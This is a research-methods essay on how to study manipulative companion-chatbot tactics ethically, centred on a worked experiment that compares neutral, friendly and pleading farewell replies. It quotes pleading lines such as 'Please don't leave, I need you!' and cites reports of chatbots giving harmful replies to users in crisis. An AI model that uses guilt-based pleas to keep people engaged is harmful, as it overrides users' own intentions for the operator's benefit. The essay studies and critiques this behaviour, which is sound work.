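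Under the Belmont Report, researchers should select adults as subjects before children, and US rules normally require a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. Asking a parent can itself do harm, for instance by revealing that a teenager has been confiding in a chatbot about problems at home. So researchers have mostly used adults to test the features that the laws in Idaho and Oregon protect minors from. To learn more about the risk to minors without exposing children to anything new, researchers can have a simulated 14-year-old talk to an app to see what the app writes. They can also compare 18-year-olds with older adults to see whether a tactic works better on younger people, though neither method shows how a real 14-year-old would respond.

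### Distress, crises and private transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute reviewed the trial by Kirk and colleagues through its own research review process, and an ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute also reviewed it. Every conversation had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants received educational material every week and, at the end, a long explanation with advice on relationships with AI. Of those who completed the study, 93.2% agreed that they had enjoyed it.

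Participants used the button only for technical problems, which is somewhat reassuring. But with no reports of harm from 1,996 people, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or about one person in 670. That would be 18,000 of the 12 million monthly users that Character.AI reported. The button also records only harm that people notice, so it could miss someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot gradually and has no particular moment at which to press it.

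Researchers need to plan how a study ends because distress at losing the chatbot rose in the trial's final week. They can tell participants the end date at the start, remind them a week before, and offer them a copy of their conversations. They should also contact participants a few weeks after the study ends, since someone who misses the chatbot may replace it with a commercial one that has fewer safeguards. An optional goodbye, like the one in the trial, may give some people closure, although it left others feeling worse.

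Some participants will disclose a crisis. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which a small percentage of companion app users did so, and the chatbots often gave inadequate or even harmful replies. Researchers must therefore abandon the script when a participant mentions suicide. It would be indefensible, for example, to give that person a flat reply because an extinction test calls for one.

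Researchers can easily underestimate the work of monitoring conversations for crises. Suppose 2,000 people have 20 conversations each, and 20 of those 40,000 conversations contain a real crisis. A detector that catches 19 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations will raise about 419 alerts. Over 20 weekdays, staff would have to read about 21 alerts a day to find roughly one real crisis. If the chatbot is available overnight, someone has to be on duty then. The researchers should keep participants whose conversations are flagged in the analysis, in their original groups, unless they withdraw their data.

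The transcripts are sensitive. When Kirk and colleagues asked people how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts with the chatbot, the average answer was 68.2 out of 100, and it was higher for the warm versions. The extinction test would encourage personal disclosures further by rewarding people for them. Participants should be able to read their transcripts at the end and delete anything they regret sharing.

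Protecting privacy can also prevent other researchers from checking a study. De Freitas and colleagues published their data and code, but their ethics board's restrictions kept them from sharing the transcripts, so outsiders cannot check whether the promise of "one more thing" was empty. Publishing only the chatbot's side would help, but its replies may repeat what people told it. A safer solution is to ask participants for separate permission to let approved researchers read the transcripts on a secure computer.

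### Removing a feature instead of adding one

Most of the experiments so far expose people to something that may be harmful. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting people who already use a product with the suspect feature and removing that feature for a randomly chosen half. For example, if an app responds to goodbyes with pleas to stay, half the volunteers would receive a plain farewell for a month, while the others would use the app as before. Afterwards, everyone could choose which version to keep.

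| Design | New exposure to the feature | Main risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing it from an app people already use | None | Losing something they value | Misses people who have already quit the app |
| One short session | Minutes | Brief discomfort or embarrassment | Little evidence about attachment |
| Several weeks of use | Hours | Attachment, lost time, distress at the end | Boards may require researchers to exclude people at high risk |

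Removing a manipulative feature is the best way to study people at high risk. An ethics board might well let researchers stop a chatbot from pleading with someone who is struggling to quit, even if it would never let them give that person a chatbot that pleads. Gambling researchers could likewise turn off the celebration of losses for people who already play online.

Removing a feature can still hurt people, as it did when Replika dropped erotic roleplay. Cutting one sentence from a farewell is unlikely to upset anyone, but making a companion less warm could upset people who are attached to it. Researchers should begin with features that users don't value, and let people switch the original version back on. They should keep those who switch back in the analysis, because that choice is informative.

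If use hardly changes when the pleading stops, the pleading may have had no effect, or people may have formed a habit that continues without it. A short session with new users can help separate these explanations by showing whether the tactic can influence them. It therefore works well alongside the removal design, which shows whether the tactic still matters to existing users.

### Companies' own experiments

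Companies can run removal experiments most easily because they control the product. They can add features just as easily, often without outside review. The Common Rule covers research that US federal agencies conduct or fund, though many universities apply it more widely. The final 2018 version omitted a proposal to extend the rule to clinical trials without federal funding, according to UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule*. Even that extension would probably not have covered a test of farewell messages.

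Another gap comes from the definition of research, which the Belmont Report describes as an activity designed to contribute to general knowledge. A company that compares two farewell messages to decide which to use can argue that it is only improving its product. It may therefore be able to show a pleading farewell to millions of users who have merely accepted its terms of service, while a university researcher needs approval to show the same message to 200 informed volunteers. The commission that wrote the Belmont Report expressly declined to set a policy on social experimentation and left the problem to a successor body.

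In its best-known experiment, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts that 689,003 users saw for one week in 2012, to find out whether their own posts would change. Users had not agreed to this particular study. Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had collected the data.

An internal Google DeepMind board, chaired by independent academics, supervised the studies by Akbulut and colleagues. Such a board is better than no review, and it may understand the technology better than a university's would. But outsiders cannot know which product tests a company never sends to its board. Companies could address this by publishing a register of every experiment that aims to increase the time people spend with a chatbot, including the number of users and the results.

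Outside researchers would also need access. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Character.AI has far fewer. The law also does not let researchers switch a feature off. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" that would protect good-faith AI researchers from account bans and lawsuits. This would help people who audit apps from the outside, as De Freitas and colleagues did, but would not let them run a removal experiment either.

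The closest precedent comes from social media. During the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics design experiments on Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. In one, the researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months. In another, they showed posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's selection, and people spent much less time on the platforms. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, praised the quality of the work but described its independence as "by permission", because Meta had set the terms. A regulator could change this for companion apps by requiring large operators to host a few experiments a year. An outside board would approve each experiment, and outside researchers would be free to publish whatever they find.

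## A worked study plan with numbers

An outside team doesn't need a company's permission to experiment on a companion chatbot it builds itself. The planned study tests whether an emotional farewell keeps adults chatting longer than they intend, without benefit to them. Participants in the published farewell experiment had not chosen when to stop and lost nothing by staying, so participants in the planned study set their own stopping time and face a small penalty for passing it.

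### The session

The researchers recruit adults online and use a model with public weights so they can keep it unchanged. Before the chat, each participant decides how long to talk, from 10 to 20 minutes, and writes the goodbye they want to send. Participants earn 20 cents for each minute up to their chosen time, so the hourly rate is the same for short and long chats. When the time comes, the software lets them finish any message they are typing, sends their goodbye, and randomly chooses one of three replies.

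| Group | Reply | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day." | Ends the exchange |
| Friendly | "I loved talking with you today! Anything fun planned for later on?" | Invites an answer without pressure |
| Pleading | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | Applies emotional pressure |

The neutral and pleading replies come from De Freitas and colleagues, and both they and the friendly reply are 12 or 13 words long. If the friendly reply keeps people as long as the plea does, the pressure in the plea is probably not why they stay. Before the study, about 100 other people should rate several friendly replies so the researchers can pick the one closest to the plea in warmth. After the scripted reply, the model in every group continues under the same instructions to be friendly and never ask the person to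 stay.

A large exit button stays on the screen, and one click closes the chat. The plan omits the published experiment's confirmation step because it is a small obstacle to leaving. Everyone who reaches their planned time receives a $2 bonus, which shrinks by 10 cents for each extra minute until the chat closes after 20 extra minutes. Participants read this rule at the start and again when the software sends their goodbye. The screen does not show the shrinking bonus, because people could use it as a clock.

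Some people will leave before their planned time. They keep what they have earned, and the researchers can safely exclude them from the analysis because the software had not yet assigned them to a group.

### What to measure

The primary outcome is the number of minutes people stay past their planned time, because it compares what they did with what they had said they wanted. Anyone who leaves within 15 seconds of the reply counts as zero, since people need a few seconds to read it and click.

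The researchers also have to decide in advance how to count idle time. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a trial of chatbots that teach mindfulness, excluded only pauses longer than two hours. The median conversation with its basic chatbot lasted 3.84 minutes, so a 90-minute break would have added as much time as 23 typical conversations. A few such breaks would hardly affect the medians the trial reported, but they would badly distort an average. In the farewell study, the clock should stop after a minute without typing, scrolling or mouse movement.

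There are three secondary outcomes:

- Perceived time is each person's estimate of how long they stayed after the goodbye. Comparing it with the log shows whether they lost track of time.
- Enjoyment is a rating from 0 to 100 of the chat from the goodbye onwards, which shows whether people got something for their extra minutes. De Freitas and colleagues asked instead how enjoyable people had expected it to be to continue.
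- Regret is whether people say the next day that they wish they had left sooner, when they are no longer caught up in the conversation.

### How many people

The sample size depends mainly on the effect the study needs to detect. Researchers often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In the published experiment, people stayed 41.73 seconds after the plea and 15.91 seconds after the neutral reply. The standard deviations were 91.03 and 31.58, which combine to about 68, so

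*d* = (41.73 − 15.91) ÷ 68 ≈ 0.38.

This was the smallest of the five tactics' effects on time. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two averages. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the values to insert are 1.960 and 0.842, as listed in *Statistical primer*:

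*n* per group = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*².

Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.38 requires 109 people per group. If the true effect is half as large, the study needs 435 per group, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

It is safer to assume the smaller effect. Naqvi and colleagues advise treating published effects as upper bounds, because journals favour significant results and small studies reach significance mostly when they overestimate the effect. *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects* describes a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. Although 97% of the original studies had reported a significant result, only 36% of the replications found one in the same direction. The farewell effect may also shrink because staying now costs money and because one of the comparison replies encourages an answer.

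A study with 109 people per group would have only a 29% chance of detecting an effect of 0.19. Any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 0.27, which is 40% larger than the true effect.

Three groups allow three comparisons, and each adds a chance of a false alarm. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by three. This raises the critical value from 1.960 to 2.394 and the required sample to 581 per group. The researchers can analyse the results with Holm's version, which tests the smallest *p*-value at 1.67%, the next at 2.5% and the last at 5%. It controls false alarms equally well and detects every effect that Bonferroni's would, so 581 per group is enough.

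Leaving the chat is the outcome being measured, so it does not count as dropping out. The plan allows for 15% of participants not answering the next day's question about regret.

| Assumption | Per group | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Published effect, *d* = 0.38 | 109 | 327 |
| Half that effect, *d* = 0.19 | 435 | 1,305 |
| Corrected for three comparisons | 581 | 1,743 |
| Allowing for 15% dropout | 684 | 2,052 |

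If a further 10% leave before their planned time, the researchers need to recruit 2,280 people. Each can earn at most $7 ($4 for chatting, the $2 bonus and $1 for answering the next day), so payments to participants would total at most about $16,000.

An effect of 0.19 would have been only 13 seconds in the published experiment, which hardly matters in one session. Times will probably vary more in the new study, because people can stay for 20 extra minutes instead of 10. If the standard deviation is 2.5 minutes, an effect of 0.19 is about 29 seconds. Half a minute is a reasonable minimum for a difference worth acting on, so the sample would be about the right size. A pilot with a few dozen people per group can check the standard deviation. Naqvi and colleagues warn against using a pilot to estimate the effect itself, because estimates from small samples are too unstable.

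### Many zeros and a few long stays

Most people will probably leave at once, while a few stay for many minutes. The published control group had a similarly lopsided spread, with an average of 15.9 seconds and a standard deviation of 31.6 seconds. A bell curve with those values would put 31% of people below zero seconds. Pisklak and colleagues made the same objection to the statistics in Kassinove and Schare's study of near misses. Researchers can still compare averages if each group has hundreds of people, but a difference in averages won't show whether more people stayed or the same number stayed longer.

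A two-part model separates these possibilities. One part, usually a logistic regression, predicts whether a person stays at all, and the other predicts how long they stay if they do. *Studying dietary intake in daily life through multilevel two-part modelling* uses this approach to model whether people ate during a given period and, if so, how much. *Two-Part and Related Regression Models for Longitudinal Data* (Farewell, Long and colleagues, 2017) also describes models for data in which zeros can arise in two ways. For example, an arthritis patient without joint damage may never develop it, or may not have developed it yet. In this study, a zero means only that the person left on time, so the simpler two-part model is enough.

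These results are invented:

| | Neutral | Friendly | Pleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed past the planned time | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Average extra minutes among those who stayed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Average extra minutes across everyone | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The bottom row is the product of the two rows above it. The plea doubles the overall average compared with the friendly reply, because a third more people stay (40 ÷ 30 ≈ 1.33) and those who stay do so for 50% longer (3.0 ÷ 2.0 = 1.5), and 1.33 × 1.5 ≈ 2. The friendly reply leads more people to stay than the neutral one, but not for longer.

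The middle row needs caution because random assignment no longer guarantees that the people being compared are alike. Out of every 100 people, 30 stay after the friendly reply and 40 after the plea, and the extra ten may differ from the other 30. Suppose the shortest ten stays after the plea average half a minute and the longest ten average seven minutes. The other 30 people then average 3.8 minutes if the extra ten have the shortest stays, and 1.7 minutes if they have the longest. The plea's effect on people who would have stayed anyway could therefore be anything from a loss of 0.3 minutes to a gain of 1.8.

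In *Logs with zeros?*, Chen and Roth (2022) recommend reporting such a range, known as Lee bounds, but it can be too wide to be very informative. They apply the method to a South African trial that gave jobseekers certified test results to show employers. Among people who would have worked anyway, the effect on weekly hours could have been anything from a loss of 6.7 to a gain of 2.8. In the chatbot study, the bounds also depend on the assumption that nobody who would stay after the friendly reply would leave at once after the plea. That could be false, since some people find a needy chatbot off-putting. The main test should therefore compare the overall averages, with the two-part results used to help explain any difference.

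Researchers often analyse log(1 + minutes) to reduce skew in the data, but the result then depends on the unit. If the plea moves one person from zero to two minutes and another from two to four, the first change counts about twice as much as the second when time is measured in minutes, and about seven times as much when it is measured in seconds. Chen and Roth reanalysed economics papers that had used a similar transformation, and in half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimated effect by more than 100%. To express the effect as a percentage, they suggest comparing the averages directly, and Poisson regression is a convenient way to do this. In the invented example, average extra time is 100% higher with the plea than with the friendly reply, whatever the unit.

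### What each result would mean

The researchers should publish a table like this before they collect any data, so they cannot choose an interpretation afterwards. "Enjoyment" and "regret" compare the pleading group with the friendly group.

| Minutes past the planned time | Enjoyment and regret | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pleading longer than friendly | No more enjoyment, more regret | Harmful manipulation |
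| Pleading longer than friendly | No more enjoyment, no more regret | Pressure kept people past their own plan, but the harm was slight |
| Pleading longer than friendly | More enjoyment, no more regret | More engaging but not shown to be manipulative |
| Pleading longer than friendly | More enjoyment, more regret | Unclear, and a reason to study longer use |
| Pleading and friendly similar, both longer than neutral | Any | Inviting an answer keeps people, and pressure adds nothing that matters |
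| Pleading shorter than friendly | Any | The plea drives people away |
| All three similar | Any | No effect worth acting on after a single chat |
| Too uncertain to place in a row above | Any | Inconclusive |

The top row meets all three parts of the standard for harmful manipulation: cause, mechanism and cost. In the next row, people still acted against a stated intention and lost a few cents, but the next day they didn't mind. A regulator might reasonably ignore this after one chat but worry about it if an app used pleas every night.

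"More engaging but not shown to be manipulative" means that people stayed longer and seem to have benefited. The chatbot could still be manipulative, because even a plea that is pleasant to read can work by making people feel guilty. But the study would give no grounds for accusing the company of harming its users.

"Similar" and "no more" also need definitions. Two groups count as similar only if the results rule out a difference of 30 seconds. This is achievable because 581 people per group and a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes give a margin of error of about 17 seconds. For enjoyment, the researchers could require the results to rule out a gain of 5 points. Ratings in the published experiments typically had standard deviations of around 30 points, which would give a margin of about 3.5 points. The sample is also large enough to detect a rise in regret from 5% of people to 10%.

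The time estimates help explain a delay. If people in the pleading group knew how long they had stayed, they more likely stayed because of pressure or politeness than because they lost track of time.

If the plea had no effect, that wouldn't refute the published experiment. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) studied methods for judging replications, using data from a project that repeated 274 social science findings. They conclude that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite verdict. Here the new design also differs from the old one, so a third study might be needed to show whether the price of staying had removed the effect.

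### What a reviewer should check

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and act to confirm it, which psychologists call a demand effect. A chatbot that suddenly begs may make the purpose obvious. The shrinking bonus reduces this risk, because participants lose money by going along. Researchers should also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, as De Freitas and colleagues did in their later experiments. They can report the results with and without those who guessed correctly, but should keep everyone in the main analysis, since the plea may prompt the guess.

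Politeness is harder to classify because a plea may work by making people feel rude if they ignore it. The reviewer should ask how much of the extra time people spent on a single polite reply. The researchers can repeat the analysis, counting anyone who sent only one more goodbye as having left on time. If the effect disappears, the plea drew a polite reply but did not otherwise prolong the conversation.

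An exclusion rule can bias a study if it depends on what happened after random assignment, even if the rule was set in advance. De Freitas and colleagues excluded 17 of 1,178 people from their main experiment for failing questions asked at the end, too few to matter much. In their study of an imaginary app, they excluded 49 of 1,186, and one of the questions tested whether people recognised the chatbot's farewell. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is probably easier to remember than "Okay. That's all for now", so the rule may have removed more inattentive people from the control group than from the others. Attention checks should come before the farewell.

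The software should also save each exit time separately, because the chat logs may not show when people left. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) measured chat duration from a participant's first message to their last, and dropped sessions with fewer than two messages. This was reasonable for a secondary check on attitudes. In a study of the minutes after a goodbye, the same rules would drop people who left immediately and record no time for people who stayed to read without replying. In some of that paper's studies, the server also failed to save every conversation when it was busy. The paper's main results did not depend on the logs, but a farewell study's results would.

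Finally, public weights prevent updates during the study, but the chatbot's behavior can still change within a conversation. After the scripted reply saying it needs the user, the model may produce more pleas despite its instructions, so raters should check a sample of the later messages with the scripted reply hidden. If the pleading continued, the researchers should not attribute the whole effect to one sentence, because the study tested a series of pleas.
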